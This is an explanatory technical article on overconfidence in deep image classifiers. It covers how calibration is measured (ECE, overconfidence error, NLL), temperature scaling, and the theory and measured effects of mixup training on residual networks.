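# Mixup of images and hidden features as a remedy for overconfidence in deep image classifiers

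## Overconfidence in image classifiers and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as cat and truck, or benign and malignant. Most are now deep neural networks, which consist of many layers with numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights step by step until the network's outputs match the labels that people gave to a large set of example images. The network outputs a probability for every class. Its answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*.

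A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence, so that about seventy of a hundred answers given with 70% confidence are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that should hand a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. This only works if confidence drops when errors become likely. An *overconfident* network, whose confidence is higher than its accuracy, keeps some doubtful cases it should hand over, while an *underconfident* one, whose confidence is lower than its accuracy, hands over too many. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, is one of several attempts to reduce overconfidence.

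### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, a *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so it chooses the first class with 84% confidence. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the answer the same but raises the confidence to 98%. Training can therefore make a network much more confident by increasing its logits, without changing any of its answers.

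### Why training keeps pushing confidence up

Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the probabilities fit the label. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy. Write the label as weights $q_1,\dots,q_K$ that add up to one; the loss on one image is then

$$\ell = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k$$

An ordinary label is *one-hot*: it has weight 1 on the true class $y$ and 0 on all the others, and the loss reduces to $-\log p_y$. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) sets out what follows. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is simply

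$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

For the true class this is $p_y - 1$, which is always negative because softmax never reaches exactly 1 for finite logits. Training moves each logit against its slope, so it keeps raising the true class's logit and lowering the rest, even when the prediction is already correct. In the example above, if the first class is the true one, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02, although the network was already right.

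A network that classifies all its training images correctly can still easily lower its loss by making its logits bigger. This does no harm on the training images, where the network is always right, but the logits are also inflated on new images, where it is sometimes wrong. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) describes an idealized case of this in linear classifiers. If the classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, plain cross-entropy training drives the size of the weights toward infinity.

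Deep networks also drift into overconfidence in practice. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) followed a 16-layer network (VGG-16) as it trained on a collection with 100 classes. The network was underconfident at first, but its confidence kept rising after its accuracy on held-out images levelled off, and it ended up overconfident.

If a label gives the true class a weight of 0.9 instead of 1 and splits the remaining 0.1 among the other classes, the slope $p_k - q_k$ is zero once the predicted probabilities match those weights, and raising the true class's logit any further increases the loss. The 2015 Inception paper proposed *label smoothing*, which spreads the label's weight in this way, by the same small amount for every image.

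### Residual networks

Much of the evidence on mixup and confidence comes from residual networks, or ResNets. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced them to make very deep networks trainable, after finding that a plain 34-layer network made more errors than a plain 18-layer one, even on the training images. A ResNet consists of *blocks*, each with two or three layers of filters and a *skip connection* that carries the block's input $x$ around those layers and adds it to their output, $y = F(x) + x$. If a block's layers don't help, training can shrink $F$ toward zero, so that the block passes its input on almost unchanged. Adding skip connections reduced the 34-layer network's error on ImageNet from 28.5% to 25.0%.

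Blocks are grouped into *stages*. Within a stage, the grids of features stay the same size. At the start of each later stage, their width halves and the number of filters usually doubles. The ImageNet version has four stages, with grids 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells wide. The version for small images has three stages, with grids 32, 16 and 8 cells wide, and is $6n+2$ layers deep, as *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes. The much-studied ResNet-110 has $n=18$. After the last stage, the network averages each grid to a single number, and a final linear layer turns these averages into logits.

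### The image collections

Five datasets come up again and again:

- **CIFAR-10**: colour images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes of animals and vehicles, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- **CIFAR-100**: the same format and the same totals, but 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images per class.
- **SVHN**: 32×32 crops of house-number digits from Google Street View, with 26,032 test images and about 600,000 for training if one counts the large "extra" set.
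- **Tiny-ImageNet**: 200 of the ImageNet classes at 64×64 pixels, 500 training images per class.
- **ImageNet**: photographs in 1,000 classes, 1.28 million for training and 50,000 for validation.

### Putting a number on the gap

Calibration cannot be measured on a single prediction, because the prediction is either right or wrong. The standard approach is to sort the test images by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width and compare the share of correct answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the mean confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, in each bin $B_m$. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. The points lie on the diagonal if the network is calibrated, below it if the network is overconfident, and above it if the network is underconfident. The diagram does not show how many images each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

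*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each gap by its bin's share of the $n$ images:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

This invented example uses 100 test images and three bins. Networks A and B have the same confidences and differ only in how often they are right.

| Bin | Images | Mean confidence | A: correct | B: correct | Gap (both) | Weighted gap |
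|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 2 (0.20) | 4 (0.40) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 (0.40) | 18 (0.60) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.80 | 39 (0.65) | 57 (0.95) | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Networks A and B both have an ECE of 0.13, but A is overconfident in every bin (mean confidence 66%, accuracy 53%) and B is underconfident in every bin (mean confidence 66%, accuracy 79%). ECE doesn't distinguish between them because its formula uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy. A method that lowers confidence can therefore make an overconfident network underconfident without changing its ECE.

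Thulasidasan and colleagues therefore also report an *overconfidence error*, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and weights them by confidence:

$$\text{OE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{conf}(B_m)\,\max\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m),\,0\bigr)$$

Network A has an overconfidence error of 0.09, and network B has an error of 0. A low overconfidence error does not mean a network is well calibrated, because a network with 10% confidence in every prediction would also have a low error.

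The fourth measure needs no bins. *Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss computed on test images,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class of image $x_i$. Confident mistakes are expensive: giving the true class a probability of 0.10 costs 2.3, and giving it 0.01 costs 4.6. On average, only the true probabilities minimise NLL. The drawback is that it mixes calibration with accuracy, so a better NLL may just mean fewer errors.

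### How far to trust ECE

The value of ECE depends on the bins and can be too high or too low. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network has ten images in a bin, all at 75% confidence. It cannot get exactly 7.5 of them right, so the bin shows a gap. ECE counts every gap as positive, so the gaps never average out. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, describe binned ECE as biased upwards. They built test cases with a known calibration error from two-class classifiers of tabular data. Most estimators that fit their correction to the same data they evaluate, as binned ECE does, overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the runs.

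Wide bins have the opposite problem, because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a bin holds twenty images at 70% confidence, of which twelve are classified correctly, and twenty at 90%, all classified correctly. Each group is off by ten points, but the bin as a whole has 80% confidence and 80% accuracy, so it adds nothing to ECE. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, analyses the trade-off between letting errors cancel in too few bins and having too few samples in each of too many bins, for a related measure that uses the whole predicted distribution. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes that no default number of bins suits every case.

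In *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 calibration experiments, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) give the sensitivity of expected calibration error (ECE) to the choice of bins as one reason why two papers on the same method can reach contradictory conclusions. They prefer to compare corrections by scores such as negative log-likelihood (NLL). A fall in ECE from 16% to 5% should hold under any sensible choice of bins, but a difference of half a percentage point between two training methods, measured on 10,000 test images, may well be noise.

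### The finding of 2017

A 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues made overconfidence a standard topic. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. The ResNet was far more accurate, with a test error of 27.8% against 44.9%. But its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's was close to its own. The ResNet's ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. If confidence exceeded accuracy in nearly all of the ResNet's bins, as the reliability diagram suggests, its average confidence was about 89% at an accuracy of 72%.

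ECE grew when they made ResNets deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (a rescaling of features between layers) to a small network, or reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They were careful not to claim causes, but the pattern fits the account of growing logits, since a larger network fits its training images more easily and a weaker penalty lets the weights grow. Their training curves fit it too. Late in the training of a 110-layer ResNet, test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse. The network was choosing the right class more often even as its probabilities became less reliable, which is presumably why people who tuned for accuracy alone did not notice the problem.

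### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also popularised the simplest repair. *Temperature scaling* takes a finished network, freezes its weights, and divides all logits by a single number $T > 0$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

One finds $T$ by minimising NLL on held-out labelled images, which takes a fraction of a second because $T is a single number. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, so the method can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. With $T=2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and confidence falls from 84% to 63%. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

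Guo and colleagues measured these values before and after scaling, with 15 bins:

| Network and dataset | Test error | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
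| ResNet-152, SVHN | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

(For SVHN, they used a variant that skips random blocks during training.) The first two rows also show why NLL cannot replace ECE. Before scaling, the overconfident ResNet has the better NLL purely because it makes fewer mistakes.

Temperature scaling is a strong baseline for any training method meant to improve calibration, since fitting one number after training removed most of the ResNets' ECE with very little computation. However, the same $T$ moves every image's confidence in the same direction, so it can't correct both errors in a network that is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. It also uses up labelled images, 5,000 of them in the CIFAR experiments, which is a real drawback when labels are scarce.

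### Newer image models

Some image classifiers developed since the 2017 result are underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six networks on ImageNet. The older designs, including ResNet-50, were overconfident, while three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were systematically underconfident. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer, so adjusting one number again corrected most of the newer network's calibration error, this time by raising its confidence.

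The pattern did not hold on four collections of medical images. There, the trade-off between accuracy and calibration disappeared, and the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, had the lowest calibration errors. Hekler and colleagues suspect the cause is how the newer networks were trained, with huge pretraining sets, heavy data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and strong regularisation. Architecture could also contribute, and they ran no experiment to separate these causes.

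## How blending two images and their labels lowers confidence

Mixup is a form of data augmentation, like cropping or mirroring the training images, except that it changes the labels too. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced it to improve accuracy and to stop networks from memorising their training set. Lower confidence was a by-product. Their method takes two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with one-hot labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ and trains the network on

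$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The blended image looks like a double exposure, and its soft label weights the two classes in the same proportion as the pixels. Blending happens only during training, so the network gets ordinary images at test time. This version of the method is called *input mixup* because the blending happens at the input.

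Training proceeds in batches, groups of perhaps 128 images that the network processes together. The simplest way to find partners is to shuffle a copy of the batch:

```
for each batch of images x and one-hot labels y:
    lam   = random draw from Beta(alpha, alpha)
    perm  = random reordering of the batch
    x_mix = lam * x + (1 - lam) * x[perm]
    y_mix = lam * y + (1 - lam) * y[perm]
    p     = softmax(network(x_mix))
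    loss  = average over the batch of -sum(y_mix * log(p))
    adjust the network's weights to reduce loss
```

MMPretrain, an open-source library for image classification, uses the same method, with one $\lambda$ for the whole batch. Zhang and colleagues found that blending images within a batch works as well as blending them with images from a separately loaded batch. Blending three or more images did not improve results further, and blending only images of the same class removed the benefit.

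Mixup blends each training image with another chosen at random. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a 2026 introduction, instead describes blending each image with a neighbour, a training image with similar features. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods. An 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 had an error of 5.0% when partners came from each image's 200 nearest neighbours, against 4.2% with random partners.

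### One pair worked through

Take a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, with $\lambda = 0.7$. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture gets brightness 170 in the blend. The label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, with zero for every other class, and the cross-entropy loss is $-0.7\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log p_{\text{dog}}$. This is what some possible predictions cost, next to their cost if the label were simply "cat":

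| Prediction | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the label "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 99% cat, 1% dog | 1.39 | 0.01 |
| 90% cat, 10% dog | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 70% cat, 30% dog | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 50% cat, 50% dog | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With the soft label, the 99% cat prediction has the highest loss of the four. The loss rises to 2.05 if the remaining 1% is spread evenly over nine other classes. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is still $p_k - q_k$, which for the cat is now $0.99 - 0.7 = +0.29$, so the training step lowers the cat's logit and raises the dog's. With the one-hot label, the slope would have been $-0.01$, and the step would have raised the cat's logit slightly.

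The lowest possible loss on this blend is 0.61. Averaged over all blends, with ten equally common classes and $\lambda$ uniform between 0 and 1, the minimum is 0.45, which a network would reach by outputting the exact soft label for every blend. An ordinary network can push its training loss toward zero by inflating its logits, but with mixup this increases the loss.

### Vicinal risk

Ordinary training minimises the *empirical risk*, the average loss over the $n$ training examples. This puts no constraint on the network elsewhere, so a large network can memorise the examples and still behave erratically between them. In 2000, *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, by Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, proposed instead replacing each training point with a neighbourhood, or vicinity, and minimising the average loss over points drawn from all the neighbourhoods. Examples include adding random noise to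 an image, mirroring it or cropping it, while keeping its label. All three assume that every image in a neighbourhood has the same label as the original.

In mixup, the neighbourhood of an example consists of the straight lines that connect it to every other training example, and the label changes steadily along each line. The risk is

$$R_{\text{mix}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{i,\,j,\,\lambda}\bigl[\,\ell(\tilde{y},\, f(\tilde{x}))\,\bigr]$$

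where $f$ is the network, $\ell$ is the loss, $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the blended image and its soft label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all $n^2$ ordered pairs of training images and all draws of $\lambda$. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so a network almost never trains on the same blend twice. Zhang and colleagues wanted the network to behave linearly between training images, since a straight line is about the simplest behaviour available. They compared two otherwise identical networks on blends of CIFAR-10 images. The mixup network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image, and its output changed less steeply with the input.

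### What α does

The mixing weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. The distribution is symmetric, so the average of $\lambda$ is always one half, and α only controls the spread. At α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Below 1, values near 0 and 1 become more likely. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of blends consist of at least 90% one image, compared with 20% at α = 1. As α approaches zero, mixup approaches ordinary training. Large values of α push $\lambda$ toward one half, and at α = 32 about 90% of draws fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

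The best blending strength, α, depends on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on the CIFAR collections, where the 18-layer ResNet's error fell from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, values between 0.1 and 0.4 helped, while large values caused underfitting. With α = 0.2, mixup cut ResNet-50's ImageNet error from 23.6% to 22.1% in a run of 200 passes through the data, but by only 0.2 percentage points in a run of 90. When Zhang's team replaced some CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, mixup worked best with α at 8 or 32, because blends that far from the original images make wrong labels harder to memorise.

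### The average label shrinks

The worked example shows why confidence falls on a blend. It is less obvious why confidence should also fall on an ordinary photograph. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *On Mixup Regularization*, starting by rewriting the mixup training loss in an equivalent form.

Blending 30% of image A with 70% of image B gives the same result as blending 70% of B with 30% of A. Since all ordered pairs are equally likely and the Beta distribution is symmetric, we can always put the image with the larger share first without changing the mixup risk. We call this the main image $x_i$ and write its share as $\theta = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$, which lies between 1/2 and 1. The partner $x_j$ is still a uniformly random training image.

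Now fix the main image and average over everything that can happen to it. The average partner label is $\bar{y}$, the mean label of the training set, so with $\bar\theta$ for the mean of $\theta$ the average target is

$$\tilde{y}_i = \bar\theta\, y_i + (1-\bar\theta)\,\bar{y} = \bar{y} + \bar\theta\,(y_i - \bar{y})$$

Mixup moves the label part of the way toward the mean label, $\bar{y}$. With ten equally common classes, $\bar{y}$ is 0.1 for every class, so the average target is $0.1 + 0.9\,\bar\theta$ for the true class and $0.1\,(1-\bar\theta)$ for each other class.

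At α = 1, $\theta$ is uniform between one half and 1, and $\bar\theta$ is 0.75. For other settings,

$$\bar\theta = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\alpha\,4^{\alpha}\,B(\alpha,\alpha)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, the constant that normalises the Beta density. This gives:

| α | $\bar\theta$ | Average target, true class | Average target, each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.010 |
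| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.040 |
| toward infinity | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.050 |

If a network's output depended only on the main image, training at α = 1 would stop raising the true class's logit once it was $\log(0.775/0.025) \approx 3.4$ above the others, whereas training with one-hot labels has no such limit.

### From the average label to an unblended image

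Mixup shrinks the training images toward their mean as well as softening their labels, so a network trained at α = 1 will not simply assign 77.5% confidence to every test image. The average blend of a given cat image $x_i$ is $\bar{x} + \bar\theta(x_i - \bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the pixel-by-pixel mean of the training set. The 0.775 is the target for this lower-contrast image, but test images have full contrast. Carratino and colleagues therefore suggest shrinking test images in the same way and then dividing the logits by $\bar\theta$. When the classes are equally common, the second step is temperature scaling with $T = \bar\theta$, which raises confidence and needs no held-out labels.

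A network can also distinguish a strong blend from a weak one, so soft labels alone do not force its confidence down on unblended images. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* that an idealised classifier, free to take any value at any point, gives the true class of each training image a probability of exactly 1 even under mixup. This is because only a blend of an image with itself is sure to match that image exactly, and such a blend has a one-hot label. The result also holds for classifiers that are continuous at the training images, as long as no training image lies on the line between two others when at least one of those two belongs to a different class.

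The ideal classifier is fully confident on the cat and 90% confident when a tenth of any dog, truck or frog is mixed in, so its confidence has to peak at every training image. Real networks are less able to fit such peaks. A smoother function cuts them off, because the soft targets of nearby blends pull down its confidence at the image itself. This explanation is consistent with an extreme case that Chidambaram and colleagues built from three points on a line, with the middle point in one class and the outer two in the other. A small two-layer network gave the middle point's true class a probability of 84% at α = 1 but only 40% at α = 32, where it therefore misclassified one of its own training points. CIFAR images are not lined up like this. Even at α = 1024, where practically every blend is half and half, a ResNet-18's accuracy on the original training images was within one percentage point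 of that of a ResNet-18 with ordinary training.

Mixup can lower a linear classifier's confidence without changing its answers. Chidambaram and colleagues show that it can lead to the same decision boundary as plain training, but with finite weights instead of weights that grow toward infinity. Their proof covers two-class problems in which all training points are equally far from the best boundary, which is likely for random data with many more dimensions than points. With α = 1 and two equally common classes, the loss is lowest when the training points have a logit of about 3.5, or 97% confidence, compared with nearly 100% under plain training. The average target in this problem is 87.5%, so estimating confidence from the shrunken label gives the right direction but overstates the drop.

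Carratino and colleagues plotted the confidence of a LeNet's predictions on CIFAR-10 test images. The predictions were most confident after ordinary training, less confident after label smoothing, and least confident after mixup. Thulasidasan and colleagues made the corresponding measurements on residual networks.

### The random part of each blend

Averaging over partners leaves out how individual blends differ. Carratino and colleagues write each blend as the average blend of its main image plus a random deviation, $\delta$ for the pixels and $\varepsilon$ for the label. For the cat and dog at α = 1, the pixel deviation is 30% of the dog image, minus 5% of the cat image and 25% of the mean image. The same formula applied to the labels changes the cat's target from 0.775 to 0.7, the dog's from 0.025 to 0.3, and every other class's from 0.025 to zero.

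Both deviations average out to zero, so to a first approximation they have no effect on the loss. Their squares and products do not average out. With two classes, let $f$ be the logit of the first class, $p$ its probability and $\tilde{y}$ its average target, all taken at the average blend. To second order, the deviations add these terms to the loss on each example:

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\nabla f\cdot\delta)^2\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\varepsilon\,(\nabla f\cdot\delta)\bigr] \;+\; \tfrac12\,(p-\tilde{y})\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta^{\top}\nabla^2\! f\,\delta\bigr]$$

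The first term penalises a steep network, one whose logit jumps when a little of another image is blended in. Noise on the pixels alone would also produce this term. The second term arises only because the pixels and label vary together, and it lowers the loss if the logit moves with the label. Carratino and colleagues combine the two into a single penalty on the distance between the network's slopes and those of a linear model fitted to the same data. Dropout, an older method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, pulls the slopes toward zero instead. The third term involves curvature and is zero when the prediction equals the shrunken target.

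The shrunken labels affect the steepness penalty from the random deviations through the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.01 at 99% confidence and 0.17 at 77.5%. With one-hot labels, this penalty would fade as the network became more confident on its training images. The soft labels keep $p$ away from 1, so the penalty stays active even on easy images.

The expansion is only accurate for small deviations, and mixing in 30% of a dog image is not a small one. Carratino and colleagues tested the approximation by training a LeNet on CIFAR-10 directly on the approximate loss, without the curvature term, which made training unstable. The training loss, test loss and accuracy closely followed those of real mixup, and the predictions were similarly unconfident. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) derives a simpler version that expands around the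 original images instead of the shrunken ones. This version also consists of the ordinary loss plus terms in the network's slopes and curvature. It closely matched the true mixup loss for two small models on a two-dimensional toy problem.

### Compared with label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label $y_i$ with

$$y_i^{\text{LS}} = (1-\epsilon)\,y_i + \epsilon\,u$$

where $u$ is a fixed distribution over the classes, usually uniform, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Setting $\epsilon = 1-\bar\theta$ and $u = \bar{y}$ gives exactly mixup's average label. On average, then, mixup at α = 0.2 smooths labels about as much as $\epsilon = 0.1$, and mixup at α = 1 as much as $\epsilon = 0.25$.

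For linear models with cross-entropy loss, Carratino and colleagues prove that smoothed labels make predictions less certain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and largest when it is spread evenly. With ten equally common classes and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the average entropy of predictions on the training images is at least 0.58, about that of a prediction with 89% on one class and the rest spread evenly. The theorem assumes unblended images, so it applies to only one part of mixup.

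Label smoothing gives every cat image the same target, with small equal weights on dog, truck and frog that don't depend on what the picture shows. In mixup, "dog" gets weight when a dog image is blended in, and the weight equals that image's share of the blend. The network can reduce its loss by judging how much of each class an image contains, which trains it to be less confident when the evidence is mixed.

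Zhang and colleagues took the method apart on CIFAR-10 with their 18-layer ResNet. These are the lowest test errors they found for each variant across the settings they tried:

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% |
| Label smoothing | 5.0% |
| Blended images, label of the larger share | 5.2% |
| Blended images with label smoothing | 5.0% |
| Mixup | 4.2% |

Combining image blending with label smoothing reduced error only slightly when the label did not depend on the blend. This suggests that much of mixup's reduction in error comes from matching the label to the blended image, though error rates don't measure confidence.

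The link does not require soft labels. Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019) prove in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* that the expected loss stays the same if each blend keeps the one-hot label of one of its images, provided one adjusts the distribution of $\lambda$ to match. The 70:30 blend of cat and dog is then, in effect, labelled "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" the other 30%. Cross-entropy is linear in the label weights, so these conflicting labels average out to the soft one. In the third row of the table, the same blend is always labelled "cat", which again rewards the network for near-certainty, even though the picture is 30% dog.

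Lower confidence can also make a classifier less useful. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that reject their least confident predictions, as a diagnostic network does when it hands a case to a doctor. Label smoothing consistently made this rejection less effective on a range of large tasks. They attribute this to smoothing's effect on the loss gradients, which hold down the largest logit more when the prediction is probably right than when it is probably wrong. Right and wrong answers then become harder to tell apart by their confidence. Mixup's labels are the same on average as smoothed labels, so mixup may carry some of the same risk, but the analysis does not cover labels that change with the image.

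## What input mixup does to the measured confidence of residual networks

In 2019, Thulasidasan and colleagues measured both the errors and the calibration of networks trained with mixup, since the first mixup experiments had not measured calibration. They trained a 34-layer ResNet and the 16-layer VGG network (VGG-16) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, VGG-16 on STL-10 (another ten-class photo collection), and an 18-layer ResNet on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing). They trained each network for 200 passes through the data.

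They compared mixup with ordinary training and with two other methods that discourage certainty, label smoothing and a *confidence penalty*. The penalty keeps the one-hot labels but adds a term to the loss that grows as the predicted probabilities concentrate on one class. They left out temperature scaling because it works after training and generally gives good calibration. The study therefore doesn't show whether mixup does better than fitting a single temperature on held-out images.

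On STL-10 and CIFAR-100, most points in the ordinary networks' reliability diagrams lay on the overconfident side. Mixup moved the points toward the diagonal, most visibly at high confidence, and generally had the lowest ECE of the four methods. ECE was lowest with α between 0.2 and 0.4 and rose at larger values because the networks became underconfident. The overconfidence error, which ignores underconfidence, kept falling as α grew.

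### The ResNet-18 figures

An appendix gives exact numbers for ResNet-18:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.12% | 2.3% | 78.28% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.16% | 1.9% | 79.57% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04% | 10% | 79.54% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.51% | 8.9% | 79.08% | 6.6% |
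| Confidence penalty, weight 0.1 (CIFAR-10) or 1 (CIFAR-100) | 95.55% | 4.6% | 78.47% | 60% |

Input mixup raises accuracy by about one percentage point on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This gain hardly depends on α, but the ECE depends on it heavily. At α = 1, the ECE is about four times as high as with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and almost twice as high on CIFAR-100.

Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute the high ECE at α = 1 to underconfidence, and the CIFAR-10 results confirm this. A network that is right on 96% of images can be overconfident by at most 4 points on average, even if it gives every answer with 100% confidence. At least 6 of the 10 points of ECE must therefore come from underconfidence. By the same reasoning, at least 4.4 of the 8.9 points for label smoothing come from underconfidence.

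A confidence penalty this strong could produce the 60% figure, though it looks like a misprint. With 100 classes and a penalty weight of 1, the loss on a training image is lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of only 28%. This makes the penalty's result a poor baseline for judging mixup.

The improvements at small α are much less certain than the deterioration at α = 1. On 10,000 test images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.2 points for a network that is 95% accurate and 0.4 points for one that is 78% accurate. The fall in ECE on CIFAR-10, from 2.3% to 1.9%, is too small to mean much. The fall of 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 is larger, but the table gives one value per method and no spread between runs, so it doesn't show how much ECE would vary with different starting weights. Another table in the same appendix lists input mixup on CIFAR-100 with the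 same accuracy, 79.57%, but an ECE of 4.7%. If that figure is right, ECE fell by only about 0.2 points, from 4.9%.

Without mixup, the networks Thulasidasan and colleagues tested were also less overconfident than the ResNet-110 that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, which had an ECE of 16.5%. Thulasidasan and colleagues measured each network after the epoch with the best validation accuracy. Confidence often keeps rising after accuracy levels off, so this choice can make ordinary training look better calibrated than it would at the end of a run.

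### ImageNet

For ImageNet, Thulasidasan and colleagues used ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, a deeper related network whose blocks split their filters into parallel groups. They trained the networks until the true class was among the five most probable for 93% of images. Mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing on ResNeXt-101 but not on ResNet-50.

Mixup was about 0.4 points more accurate than the other methods. *S²-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accuracies from earlier work: mixup changed ResNet-18 from 70.04% to 69.98%, ResNet-34 from 73.85% to 73.97% and ResNet-50 from 76.83% to 77.12%. With 50,000 validation images, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so only the ResNet-50 gain is larger than the standard error, and only slightly.

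### Blended images with hard labels

Mixup could improve calibration in two ways. It supplies practically unlimited new images, and a network with unlimited data should learn the true class probabilities. It also softens the labels. To separate the two effects, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended images as before but gave each blend the one-hot label of the image with the larger share. The network still saw new images throughout training, but the calibration benefit of full mixup did not appear on any of the datasets and architectures they show, so extra images alone can't explain that benefit.

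This is good evidence that the labels matter, but it doesn't show that each label has to be soft. The hard labels in this test are systematically wrong because they always favour the larger share. Archambault and colleagues' result implies that one-hot labels drawn at random in the right proportions would give the same expected loss as soft ones, so the labels need to match the blend only on average.

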